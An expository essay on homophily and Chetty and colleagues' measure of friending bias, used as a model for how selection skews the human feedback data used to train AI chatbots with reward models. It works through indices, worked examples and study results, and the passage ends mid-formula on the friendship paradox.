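# Friending bias and homophily as a model for selection effects in AI feedback data

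## Homophily, selected samples and training from feedback

Homophily is the tendency of people to have ties with others who resemble them more often than random linking would produce. Sociologists have found it in marriages, friendships, work contacts and advice networks. It affects what people know, because most people learn a good deal from their acquaintances (what a job pays, how the neighbours vote, whether a treatment works), and those acquaintances are not a random sample.

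Companies that build AI chatbots collect records of which answers people liked and train their systems to produce more answers of that kind. The people and judgements in those records are not a random sample. Homophily is a skew that researchers have measured for about a century, which makes it a candidate model for the newer and less studied skew in AI feedback.

### Group size and the excess beyond it

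Some homophily comes from who is available to befriend. In a town that is 90% Catholic, a Catholic who chose friends at random would have a circle that was about 90% Catholic. In their review *Birds of a Feather*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) call this baseline homophily, and they call any excess over it inbreeding homophily. In the United States, the excess is largest for race and ethnicity. In one national survey, only 8% of adults who named at least two confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of the racial mixing that random choice would produce.

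To measure the excess, let w be a group's share of the population and H the share of its members' friendships that stay inside the group. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2007), in *An Economic Model of Friendship*, use an index that goes back to the sociologist James Coleman:

excess = (H − w) / (1 − w)

The index is 0 when friendships follow group sizes and 1 when all of a group's friendships are inside the group. It divides by 1 − w because a large group's share of friendships inside the group can't rise far above its share of the population. Two groups can have the same share of friendships inside the group and still behave very differently. Suppose that share is 96% for both, but the first group makes up 95% of the population and the second 5%. The index is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, for the first and 0.91/0.95, or about 0.96, for the second. In one American high school in their data, white students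 were 51% of the school and Black students 38%, and both groups had 85% of their friendships with their own group. The index is 0.69 for the white students and 0.76 for the Black students.

It is tempting to read the excess as preference, and McPherson and colleagues warn against doing so. Clubs, school tracks and workplaces sort people before anyone chooses a friend, and so do traits that go together, such as race and income. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010), in *Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance in high school friendship*, tried to separate whom students prefer from whom they meet, using 84 American high schools. By their estimates Asian students valued a friendship outside their group at 90% of one inside it, so preference played a small part, but they met other Asian students far more often than numbers alone would predict. White students showed no bias in meetings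 and valued outside friendships at 75%. These figures lean heavily on the model, since nobody watched who met whom: the researchers inferred preferences from how the number of friendships changed with the mix of students available to meet. (Friending bias, a related measure, compares a person's friends with the members of one particular group, such as a school.)

### How a selected sample misleads

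Suppose a third of a population smokes, and a non-smoker with six contacts knows one smoker. Judging by those contacts, the non-smoker would estimate that one in six people smoke, half the true share. If four of the six smoked, the estimate would be double the true share. *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* (Lee, Karimi and colleagues, 2017) uses a small network with these proportions to show that such errors can arise without wishful thinking. The non-smoker counts correctly but treats a selected sample as representative, an error called selection neglect.

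A larger sample does not cure this. In spring 2021 a survey that recruited through Facebook gathered about 250,000 responses a week from American adults, while a panel from Axios and Ipsos gathered about 1,000 per wave. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, checked both against the official count of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. By mid-May the Facebook survey was 17 percentage points too high and the small panel 4.2. For April, they calculate, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. Their analysis rests on an identity:

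error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × s

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, s is the spread (standard deviation) of the true answers, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that answer reaches the data. With roughly 250 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32. For a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, s is 0.5, so a correlation of about 0.01 is enough to produce an error of 17 points.

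The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination partly because it underrepresented people whose education ended with high school. They made up 39% of adults but 21% of the sample, even after weighting, and were less likely to have had the vaccine. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the survey's designers, argues that ρ includes errors unrelated to sampling, and that a survey can be inaccurate about levels but still useful for trends. The first point seems right, since Bradley and colleagues define ρ as covering bias from any source. The vaccine data give mixed support to the second. The error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the trend was wrong too, but the survey's ranking of the states came much closer to the official one over the spring.

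Statisticians call the probability that a given person, answer or verdict enters the data its propensity. In a fair lottery, every propensity is equal. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates unequal propensities with film ratings. Horror lovers would give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, romance lovers would do the reverse, and both mostly rate what they like. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a viewer rates half of the films they love and one in twenty of those they hate. Out of 100 of each, the viewer submits 50 five-star ratings and 5 one-star ratings, which average 4.6, while the true average is 3. Unequal propensities can also distort tests of prediction systems. In the paper's example, a standard check against the observed ratings ranks the plainly worse of two systems above the better one.

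The harm done by unequal propensities depends on what causes them. The usual terms for these causes come from a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin, though Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that even textbooks had used them inconsistently. In an app with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, if a fault deletes a tenth of the votes by pure chance, the lost votes are "missing completely at random", and the rest are a smaller but fair sample. If people on phones vote less often than people on laptops, but the app logs the device and pleased and displeased people on the same device are equally likely to vote, the missing votes are "missing at random". The name is misleading, because it means that their absence depends only on things the analyst can see. The analyst can correct the average by giving each phone vote more weight. But if displeased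 people vote more often than pleased people on the same device, the missing votes are "missing not at random", because their absence depends on the unseen values themselves, even after the analyst has accounted for everything observed. The smokers in the network example also fall into this category, because smoking itself influences who appears among a person's contacts.

Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* that the label applies to a dataset together with a chosen set of variables. If the app had failed to log the device, and phone users were also harder to please, the gaps would have gone from repairable to unrepairable. Adding variables does not always help, though. In a Swedish health survey, their results indicated that analysts should leave income out, and including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero. The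 available votes generally cannot show which case applies, because the values needed to decide are missing, so analysts have to argue from how the gaps arose.

### Training a chatbot from human feedback

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it to imitate good answers that people have written. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose steps Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

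Each comparison starts with a prompt, which is the user's question or request, and two answers to it. A rater (anyone whose judgement of an AI answer enters the record) picks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious, but we can't tell from one choice which of those qualities mattered. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

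Preference data are records of such choices, or of how raters reacted to single answers. Developers use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well an answer will go down with raters. The usual link between its scores and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Let A and B be two answers to the same prompt, and let r(A) and r(B) be the reward model's scores for them, which can be any numbers, positive or negative. The probability that a rater picks A is P = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. P is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A leads by one point, and about 0.95 when A leads by three. P depends only on the difference between the scores, as the reward-model chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement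 Learning from Human Feedback* points out, so adding ten to every score does not change P.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so most of the adjustment comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

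Developers then train the chatbot further, using the reward model in place of the raters. The chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A second term in the objective penalises the chatbot for moving far from its starting behaviour, because the reward model is imperfect and optimising strongly against it can produce answers that score well without being good. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the same records of raters' choices, a method known as direct preference optimization.

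Selection has a simple effect on these scores. With many votes on one pair, the best-fitting gap r(A) − r(B) is the logarithm of the odds among the *recorded* votes. Suppose that users as a whole split evenly between A and B, but those who prefer A are twice as likely to leave a vote. Two thirds of the recorded votes then favour A, and the reward model learns a gap of log 2, about 0.69, where the true gap is zero. In general the error is the logarithm of the ratio between the two camps' propensities. Collecting more votes in the same way leaves it untouched. If both camps vote at the same rate, however low, the error vanishes. (A real reward model sees few votes on any one pair and generalises across many, so the error will spread to similar answers in a less tidy way.)

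### Prompts, people and verdicts

Selection can affect which prompts raters judge, and a reward model has to extrapolate to subjects that no prompt covered. Selection also affects the answers, which usually come from the model being trained or a closely related one because developers find that such comparisons work better, as Lambert explains in a chapter on preference data in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters can therefore choose only among answers the model already tends to produce, and the one they prefer may still be wrong.

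Selection can affect who does the judging. Professional workforces produce much of the data for the most popular models, and consumer products add to it by showing users two answers side by side or thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Who judges matters mainly because tastes differ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists culture, expertise, fatigue, instructions and interface design among the influences on people's judgements. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, treats it as an open question whether labels that people produce at work carry over to ordinary users.

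Selection can also affect which verdicts are recorded. When a user judges an answer to be bad and closes the window, the company has no record of that verdict unless it counts the departure as implicit feedback (behaviour that a developer treats as a judgement without having asked for one). Lambert describes contracts for paid work in which the buyer expects to discard much of the early batches for poor quality. Such filtering can change the result considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's view of whether something was harmful on 18.6% of prompts. This may well have been an improvement, since careless answers are worth removing, but the majority view on those prompts depended on the rule for which verdicts to keep.

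Only some selection effects in feedback data resemble homophily. Selection is similarity-based when a source is more likely to be included because it resembles whoever selects it or the system it judges, as when a company hires raters who share its staff's outlook. A user who votes only when furious is selected by strength of feeling, regardless of whom they resemble. Both kinds of selection can bias the scores by the same amount, but a record of the raters' backgrounds would probably do much more to correct the first than the second. So it matters whether feedback to an AI system is filtered by similarity, like the experience a person hears about from friends.

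## How friending bias is measured and what causes it

Coleman's index measures how far a group's friendships with its own members exceed its share of a population. Applied to a whole country, it combines two different situations. A poor student may have no rich friends because no rich students attend the same school, or because many do but few friendships form between the two groups. Distinguishing these situations requires data on who was available to meet as well as who became friends, and the largest such dataset comes from Facebook. Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) used it in *Social capital II* to study friendship between richer and poorer Americans. They call the first situation low exposure and the second friending bias.

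### What the Facebook data record

The study covers 70.3 million Facebook users aged 25 to 44 who live in the United States, about 82% of the country's population in that age group. All had used the site in the previous 30 days and had at least 100 American friends on it.

The researchers had no data on individual incomes, so they estimated each person's socioeconomic status. For users who let Facebook store their location, they found the median household income of the small census area (about 1,500 people) where the user lived. They trained a model to predict that income from information available for all users, such as ZIP code, college and phone price, and then ranked each person against others of the same age. "High status" here means above the median and "low status" below it. The researchers kept information about a person's friends out of the model, because errors shared by friends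 would have looked like homophily. Some shared errors probably remain, since friends who live near each other often share a ZIP code.

The researchers then looked for where each friendship formed among six settings, which were high schools, colleges, workplaces, religious groups, recreational groups and neighbourhoods (ZIP codes). They used profiles, page likes and group memberships to identify which groups each user belonged to. If a user listed no high school, they inferred one from where the user's friends had gone. For users who had listed a school, this method matched it 97.4% of the time. A friendship counts towards a setting when both people belong to the same group in it, so a friendship between two colleagues who also attended the same college counts towards both settings.

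This procedure assigns only about 30% of friendships to a group, so the assigned friendships are themselves a selected sample. Two checks suggest that this selection has little effect on the results. A person's share of high-status friends among the assigned friendships correlates at more than 0.90 with the share among all their friends. Chetty and colleagues also used outside data on schooling, employment and religious membership to correct for unreported groups, and their conclusions changed little.

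Facebook links stand in for real-world friendships. Both people have to confirm a Facebook friendship, and most pairs have met. *Online Appendix & Additional Results for The Determinants of Social Connectedness in Europe* (2020) cites a survey of American users in which only 39% had any Facebook friend they had never met in person, while 91% had links to current friends and 87% to past friends, such as old classmates. The study therefore uses Facebook data to describe friendships in schools, churches and neighborhoods. It does not show how online networks themselves affect people's social circles.

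### One number from three parts

Economic connectedness is the share of a person's friends who have high status, divided by one half. It is 1 for someone with equal numbers of high- and low-status friends. Among low-status Americans it averages 0.776, so about 39% of their friends have high status.

To split this number up, let φ be the share of a person's friends who come from a given group, w the share of that group's members who have high status, and f the share of high-status people among the friends the person made there. The person's overall share of high-status friends is then the sum of φ × f over all groups. Dividing by one half, and both multiplying and dividing each term by w, gives

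connectedness = Σ φ × (w / 0.5) × (f / w)

The middle factor is the group's exposure. The last factor is one minus the person's friending bias in the group, because friending bias is 1 − f/w. So

connectedness = Σ friend share × exposure × (1 − friending bias)

This holds for anyone, however their friendships came about, since it is only a rearrangement of fractions.

Take an invented low-status worker who makes 60% of her friends in a neighbourhood where 30% of residents have high status, and 40% at a workplace where 60% of staff do. Her exposure is 0.6 at home and 1.2 at work. If 24% of her neighbourhood friends and 54% of her work friends have high status, her friending bias is 0.2 at home and 0.1 at work. Her connectedness is

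0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 0.288 + 0.432 = 0.72

which is twice the 36% of her friends who have high status, as it should be.

A friending bias of zero sounds like the absence of homophily, but it isn't quite that. High-status people make 25.4% more friends than low-status people on average, so they turn up more often in everybody's circle. Picture a group with equal numbers of each. For every 1,000 friendships that the low-status members have, the high-status members have 1,254. If nobody pays any attention to status, 1,254 out of every 2,254 friends, or 55.6%, will have high status, although only 50% of the members do. Friending bias is then 1 − 0.556/0.5, or about −0.11. In general, if high-status members make x times as many friends as low-status members, the value without homophily is

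(1 − x) / (1 + x × w / (1 − w))

The benchmark depends on the make-up of the group. With x at 1.254, it is about −0.14 where 40% of members have high status and about −0.04 where 80% do. Because the benchmark is below zero, a measured bias of zero in a balanced group reflects some homophily. The adjustment is needed because people who make many friends are over-represented in other people's circles, whether or not they resemble anyone there. Without it, this selection by habit would hide part of the selection by similarity.

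### How much of the gap is friending bias

For low-status people, friending bias is highest in neighbourhoods, at 0.17. They befriend high-status people in their ZIP code 17% less often than they would if friendships matched those people's share of the residents. The bias is lowest in religious groups, at −0.03, which is fairly close to the benchmark. With exposure held fixed, a low-status person is about 20% more likely to befriend a given high-status person in their religious group than in their neighbourhood. In all six settings, high-status people befriend each other more often than they would if friendships matched their share of the people there.

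Even where friending bias is low, as in religious groups, low-status people can have few high-status people to befriend, because richer and poorer Americans tend to attend different congregations. Most college students have high status, so low-status students have exposure above 1, and their connectedness is higher there than in any other setting. But fewer low-status people attend college. The lowest-status users also make a larger share of their friends in their neighbourhoods, where connectedness is lowest. That share is about four times as large as it is for the highest-status users.

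To weigh the three factors against each other, Chetty and colleagues constructed an average low-status person and an average high-status person from the means in each setting. Their connectedness is 0.83 and 1.53. (The first figure differs from 0.776 because it covers only the friendships that the researchers could place, and because multiplying averages loses some detail.) They then gave the low-status person the high-status person's values, one factor at a time:

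- Making friends in the same mix of settings closes 12% of the gap.
- Having the same exposure in each setting as well raises connectedness to 1.21, which closes another 42%.
- Having the same friending bias closes the remaining 46%.

The share of the gap attributed to exposure and to bias depends on which is equalised first, because the two factors multiply. In the example of the worker, suppose the high-status share of her neighbourhood rises from 30% to 50% and her friending bias falls to zero in both places, so that her connectedness rises from 0.72 to 1.08. Removing the bias accounts for a third of the rise if it happens first, but nearly half if the neighbourhood changes first, because removing bias brings more new friends when there are more high-status people around. The real data show the same pattern. When the researchers equalised bias before exposure, bias accounted for 34% of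 the gap and exposure for 54%. Their headline finding that each explains about half is a fair summary, but the share due to bias could be anywhere from a third to nearly a half depending on the order, and neither order is more correct.

The last step gives the low-status person the high-status person's tilt towards high-status friends; it does not set friending bias to zero. Not everyone could have a connectedness of 1.53 at once, because about 76% of all friends would then need to have high status, and at present rates of friendship high-status people can make up only about 56%. The split explains why two people differ, but it doesn't describe an achievable society.

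Among low-status people, connectedness averages 0.52 in the fifth of ZIP codes where it is lowest and 1.22 in the fifth where it is highest. Exposure explains 73% of that difference and friending bias explains 16%. Friending bias varies a lot between settings but little between counties, while exposure does the reverse. So a person's address mostly determines which kinds of people are nearby, and the groups they join have more influence on which of those people become friends.

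Harris, Iyer and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis in *Social Capital in the United Kingdom* with 20.5 million British Facebook users aged 25 to 64. They were able to assign 22% of friendships to nine settings, including volunteering and activism groups. They found that friending bias was the largest factor.

| Share of the gap in connectedness explained by | Mix of settings | Exposure | Friending bias |
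|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Chetty and colleagues), exposure equalised first | 12% | 42% | 46% |
| United States, bias equalised first | 12% | 54% | 34% |
| United Kingdom (Harris and colleagues), exposure equalised first | 9% | 32% | 59% |
| United Kingdom, bias equalised first | 9% | about 30% | about 60% |

The order hardly matters in the British data because the whole gap is smaller, so the factors compound little. Harris and colleagues report that high-status friends make up 49.4% of the average low-status person's friends and 60.3% of the average high-status person's. On the American scale these shares are 0.99 and 1.21, so the gap is less than a third of the American one. That comparison is somewhat doubtful, because the British estimates of status correlate at only 0.39 with the household incomes that users reported in a survey, and noise in measured status makes any society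 look more mixed than it is. The American estimates are rough too, but the two studies predicted status with different models and covered different age ranges.

In the British study, as in the American one, neighbourhoods had the highest friending bias for low-status people, but the lowest bias was in secondary schools and universities rather than in religious groups. A British user who ranks one percentage point higher in status has friends who rank 0.17 points higher on average, and close friends who rank 0.21 points higher. The people whose experiences someone hears about most are therefore probably more similar to them than their friends are overall.

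### Whether the estimates predict new friendships

The decomposition assumes that friending bias would stay the same if exposure changed. This may not hold, because a school could admit more rich students and find that everyone retreats into tighter cliques. Chetty and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing year groups within the same high school, since some happen to contain more students from rich families than others. They looked only at students whose parents were in the bottom and top fifths by status, because the differences between year groups are larger there. Where the share of top-fifth students was 10 percentage points higher, the share of top-fifth friends among bottom-fifth students was 8.9 points higher. That slope of 0.89 corresponds to a friending bias of 0.11 among the additional students. The average bias between the two groups, measured in the ordinary way, was also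 0.11.

They then asked whether a school's past bias predicts how much friendships change when exposure in a year group changes. For each year group, they measured bias using only the school's other year groups. Each additional point of bias in those groups went with a 0.61-point smaller effect of exposure on friendship. This figure should be about 1 if the bias estimates were perfect and bias never changed. Most of the shortfall seems to be noise, since each additional point of bias in the other year groups went with only 0.67 points more in the year group under study. Adjusting for this by dividing 0.61 by 0.67 gives 0.91.

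This comparison could still mislead if rich families were moving into a district at the same time as friendships there were changing for some other reason. A second test avoids this problem by using birthdays. In Texas, a child who turns five on 1 September starts school that year, while a child who turns five on 2 September waits until the next, so two nearly identical children can have different classmates. Chetty and colleagues took the quarter of pairs of neighbouring year groups that differed most, in which the richer year group had about 8 percentage points more top-fifth students. According to the paper's supplement, bottom-fifth students' share of top-fifth friends rose at the cut-off by 7.8 percentage points in the least biased quarter of schools and 6.6 in the most biased quarter (0.39 and 0.33 on the connectedness scale). The total number of friends and the proportion of girls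 changed smoothly across the cut-off, so the children on either side seem comparable.

Both tests are convincing for changes of a few percentage points in one year group. But the claim that nearly half the gap would remain under perfect integration concerns school populations very different from today's, which neither test covers.

Estimates for individual schools are also more reliable for exposure than for friending bias, because counting who is present is easier than estimating how people choose among them. The researchers measured reliability by splitting each school's students into two random halves and comparing the results. Reliability was 0.99 for exposure, meaning that almost all of the variation between schools is real, but 0.58 for friending bias by parents' status. If a school's estimated bias on that measure is 10% above average, later year groups can be expected to be about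 5.8% above average. The reliability of the bias estimates rose to 0.88 when the researchers used the students' own status as adults, which they knew for many more people. A ranking of schools by friending bias will still partly reflect chance.

Some evidence suggests that friendship has effects that presence alone does not. Comparing ZIP codes, Chetty and colleagues found that 10% higher exposure was correlated with about 2.5% higher upward mobility, measured by the adult incomes of children from poorer families. A 10% higher value of one minus friending bias was correlated with about 1.9% higher upward mobility. *Social and Economic Connectedness* (Stroebel, 2026) describes newer work that tries to separate the causal effects of having richer classmates from those of befriending them. That work found that the long-run benefits of mixed schools for poorer children depend on whether friendships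 form, and that mixing without friendship can leave those children worse off.

### Group size, tracking and the unit of measurement

In all six American settings, friending bias is higher in larger groups. One likely reason is that people in a large group can find enough others like themselves to form separate circles. A student who wants ten friends from a similar background will find them among 2,000 students but perhaps not among 40. The same reasoning may explain why, among high schools, bias is highest where about half the students come from high-status families. When either group is small, its members are less able to form their own clique.

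Bias by status is also higher in more racially diverse schools, colleges and neighbourhoods. If the richer and poorer students in a school are mostly of different races, homophily by race will show up as friending bias by status, even if none of the students care about money.

Studies of whole regions fit this picture. *Social Capital Around the World* (Bailey, 2025) draws on 550 billion links between 1.7 billion Facebook users in nearly 200 countries and territories. It finds that population density, inequality and the tendency to befriend speakers of one's own language together predict two thirds of the variation between regions in homophily by status. Stroebel adds residential segregation as another predictor. Dense cities, like large schools, offer many similar people to befriend, which may explain the link with density, but a correlation across regions can't show that it does. The link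 with inequality also appears in data from outside Facebook. *Social Network Structure, Wealth, and Wealth Inequality Across Cultures* (2026) examines who gives and receives support in communities, many of them outside the rich Western societies that earlier work relied on, and finds less economic connectedness where wealth is more unequal.

Schools can produce friending bias through the way they divide students into classes. Walter Payton and Evanston Township, two large high schools in the Chicago area, have similar shares of students from above-median families, but low-status students at Evanston are much less likely than those at Payton to befriend high-status schoolmates. Payton admits students by entrance exam, so its students are academically similar. Evanston takes everyone in its catchment area, and its students end up in different classes depending on their preparation. Across the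 country, bias is higher in schools that enrol more students in advanced and gifted courses, a practice known as tracking. If Evanston's bias fell to zero, the connectedness of its low-status students would rise by 0.15.

A hypothetical school shows how tracking can produce friending bias. Half its students have high status, and it teaches them in two tracks of equal size. The upper track is 80% high-status and the lower track is 20%. Students befriend classmates in their own track at random, and all make the same number of friends. Four fifths of the low-status students are in the lower track, where 20% of their friends have high status, and one fifth are in the upper track, where 80% do. On average, 32% of low-status students' friends have high status, compared with 50% of the school, so the school's friending bias is 1 − 0.32/0.5, or 0.36. Measured within each track, the bias is zero,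 because the shortfall comes entirely from low-status students' lower exposure to high-status classmates.

Neither figure is wrong. As Chetty and colleagues explain in their supplement, the line between exposure and friending bias depends on the unit in which one measures exposure. They chose schools and ZIP codes partly because those are units that policy can change. They also found that counties with more residential segregation by income have higher friending bias, even after allowing for exposure, which suggests that some of the 0.17 in neighbourhoods reflects who lives on which block. (The same ambiguity arises with raters, where a skew within a company's pool may come from how the company divides up the work.)

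Harris and colleagues, by contrast, write that friending bias tends to shrink as neighbourhood units get larger. In the made-up school, merging two classes into one unit raises the bias. But widening a neighbourhood also adds friends who live further away, who may be a more mixed group than the friends next door, so the net effect could go in either direction. A figure for friending bias therefore means little without the size of the unit.

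For these reasons, Chetty and colleagues use "friending bias" as a statistical term for a biased draw from the available peers, without making any claim about people's preferences. Several of the remedies they discuss do not try to change preferences. In 2018, Berkeley High School, which has more than 3,000 students, began placing its ninth-graders in small, deliberately mixed houses. Lake Highlands High School in Texas had three lunchrooms, and students chose between them based on their social group or the availability of cheap and free lunches. A building project replaced the three with one. Chetty and colleagues report no measured effect on friendships from either change and present both as ideas worth testing.

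A school can reduce friending bias without affecting other schools, which is one practical advantage over raising exposure. The number of high-status students is fixed, so a school that gains some takes them from other schools, where they might have befriended lower-status students.

### Meeting and choosing

Even within a single classroom, friending bias depends on both whom a student gets to know and whom she then befriends. For example, suppose half of a low-status student's classmates have high status. If she gets to know high-status classmates half as often as low-status ones, and befriends everyone she knows at the same rate, a third of her friends will have high status. The same is true if she knows everyone equally well but is half as likely to befriend the high-status ones. Her friending bias is 0.33 in both cases, so we can't tell from a list of her friends which process produced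 it.

Currarini, Jackson and Pin needed a model to separate people's preferences from their chances of meeting. The Facebook data include the same person in several settings, so Chetty and colleagues could test whether religious groups have low friending bias only because open-minded people join them. They found that low-status members of religious groups showed much more friending bias in every other setting than in their religious group.

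Fixed preferences about status can't be the whole explanation, because people with the same general outlook behave differently in different places. Something about the setting matters too, but it could still work partly by changing whom people choose to befriend. Members of a congregation share a faith, and people may care less about a difference in income when they have something else in common. The comparison doesn't show whether they meet different people in each place or judge them differently.

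An experiment can measure friending bias for one kind of tie by controlling who meets whom. In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) created eight Twitter accounts that looked like ordinary people and had identical descriptions except for the party they supported and how strongly they showed it. The researchers selected users who had retweeted posts by MSNBC or Fox News and estimated each user's party from the websites they shared. They then randomly chose which kind of account would follow each user and recorded who followed back.

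Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other party. The difference was 9.3 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 14% and 5%. Democrats and Republicans showed about the same bias, and the strength of the account's partisanship made no clear difference. Because accounts were assigned at random, the gap can't be due to people coming across more of their own side. Nor can it be due to real differences in age, race or hobbies, because the profiles were identical, though users may have guessed at such traits from the party label. Someone who met equal numbers from both parties and followed back at these rates would form about a quarter of their new ties across party lines, a friending bias of about 0.5.

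That is far more than the 0.17 for status in neighbourhoods, but the two figures describe very different ties. Following a stranger back takes one click and no commitment. The accounts also retweeted posts from their own political side every day, so some users may have been choosing what to read rather than whom to know. The participants were politically active, and Mosleh and colleagues caution that they represent neither Twitter users nor Americans in general. The team planned to follow 6,000 users over two weeks, but Twitter stopped the accounts from following anyone new after two days, when they had followed 842. That was enough to establish the main effect but too few to settle finer questions, such as whether strong partisans are especially drawn to each other, for which there was only weak evidence.

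Mosleh and colleagues mention software that suggests whom to follow as another possible source of partisan clustering. Their design bypasses this software because the accounts approached users directly. The result therefore shows that people sort themselves by party even without such software, but not how much the software adds.

Software that suggests friends could increase homophily by exposing users to more people like themselves, even if it has no information about anyone's politics. Many platforms suggest friends of friends. In a network with two equally large parties, where 80% of everyone's ties stay within their own party, a random friend of a friend belongs to the user's own party with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If users accept people from their own party three times as readily as others, 86% of the ties they form from these suggestions will be within the party,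 compared with 75% if the suggestions came from the whole network at random. Ranking suggestions by the number of mutual friends would probably strengthen the effect, because people in the same cluster tend to have more friends in common.

However, suggestions that are 68% own-party are still more mixed than the user's existing ties. Whether they narrow or widen the user's circle depends on whom the user would have met without them. Someone whose workplace and street are 90% own-party might end up with a more varied circle. Counts of who follows whom can't be used to tell which happens, because they reflect both the suggestions and the users' choices. Finding out would require an experiment in which a platform changed the suggestions for some users but not others and compared the ties each group then formed.

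## What people wrongly infer from a skewed circle of contacts

In the earlier example of two equally large parties, members have 80% of their ties within their own party. A member of either party who treats their contacts as a cross-section of the country will conclude that 80% of people share their politics. The true share is 50%, so they overestimate it by 30 percentage points. Someone who knows that their contacts are a skewed sample can correct for the skew, at least in part.

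### How large a minority looks from each side

Lee and colleagues measure the skew as a ratio, which is the minority's share among a person's contacts divided by its true share. A ratio below 1 means that the minority looks smaller than it is. To get the ratio for a whole group, they pool the contacts of all its members. Let w be the minority's true share, A the number of ties between two minority members, B the number between two majority members, and C the number that cross between the groups. Then

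minority's ratio = (1/w) × 2A / (2A + C)

majority's ratio = (1/w) × C / (2B + C)

A tie within a group adds two to that group's count of contacts, one for each member. In one of the paper's small networks, a third of the people belong to the minority, and 4 of the majority's 18 contacts are minority members. Dividing the minority's share of those contacts by its share of the network gives a ratio of (4/18)/(1/3), or 0.67. In a second network, most ties cross between the groups and 10 of the majority's 18 contacts are minority members, so the ratio is 1.67.

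If people in both groups have equally many contacts on average, the formulas become simpler. Write e for Coleman's index, the excess of same-group ties over what group sizes would produce. Then

minority's ratio = 1 + e × (1 − w)/w

majority's ratio = 1 − e

The majority's ratio depends only on e, while the minority's also rises as the group gets smaller.

| True share of minority | Excess (e) | Share among minority members' contacts | Share among majority members' contacts |
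|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.3 | 58% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 37% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 64% | 4% |

With an excess of 0.3, members of a 10% minority see their own group at nearly four times its true size. Both groups overestimate their own size, an error psychologists call false consensus. When most ties cross between the groups, as in heterosexual dating, the excess is negative and both groups underestimate their own size. Skewed samples can produce both errors, whereas earlier explanations of false consensus, which mostly relied on motives and habits of thought, could not explain the underestimation.

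Lee and colleagues also surveyed about 100 people each in the United States, Germany and South Korea. Participants said whether they had certain attributes, such as smoking or believing in a god, then estimated how common each was in their country and among the adults they had met face to face at least twice that year. National surveys supplied the true figures. Participants with homophilous circles mostly erred in the expected directions, and the errors were larger for smaller minorities. But when a minority was below about 20% of the population, majority members with homophilous circles sometimes overestimated it too, although their contacts should have made it look smaller. Lee and colleagues suggest random noise as the reason, since nobody can guess below zero, so errors about something rare will mostly be upward.

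This survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because each participant reported both the make-up of their circle and their guess about the country. Someone who assumes that other people are like themselves would give high answers to both questions, making it seem as if their circle had shaped their guess.

Network records avoid this problem, though they show only what people could have seen. Lee and colleagues used six networks, including one from the programming site GitHub, where 5.7% of users were women. On the model's homophily scale, 0.5 means no tendency to connect with either similar or different people. With a single value of 0.53 for both sexes, the model failed to reproduce the share of women among women's contacts. It fitted well with separate values of 0.69 for women and 0.54 for men. By the model's formulas, the separate values imply that women make up about 12% of a woman's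 contacts, while the single value implies about 6.5%. An overall figure for homophily can therefore hide most of the skew that a small group experiences.

Comparing notes with friends does little to help. In simulations with a 20% minority, averaging a person's own impression with those of their contacts improved accuracy where most ties crossed between the groups. In homophilous networks it made hardly any difference, because similar people had drawn similar samples. (Learning over many rounds of such exchanges is a separate matter.)

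### When a trait goes with popularity

A circle of contacts can mislead even without homophily, because people who make many friends are over-represented in it. As a result, people have fewer friends than their friends do, on average, which sociologists call the friendship paradox. Suppose half of a population have 2 friends each and the other half have 10, for an average of 6. The popular half fill ten of every twelve places in other people's circles, so a randomly chosen friend has 8.7 friends on average. The gap between the two averages always equals the variance of the number of friends divided by its mean, which is 16/6, or 2.7, in this example, as Lerman (2024) explains in *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks*.

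Now suppose that 60% of the popular half drink heavily, compared with 20% of the rest. The true share of heavy drinkers is 40%, but among friends it is 53%, so a minority habit looks like a majority one. In general,

perceived share − true share = ρ × (s_d / d) × s

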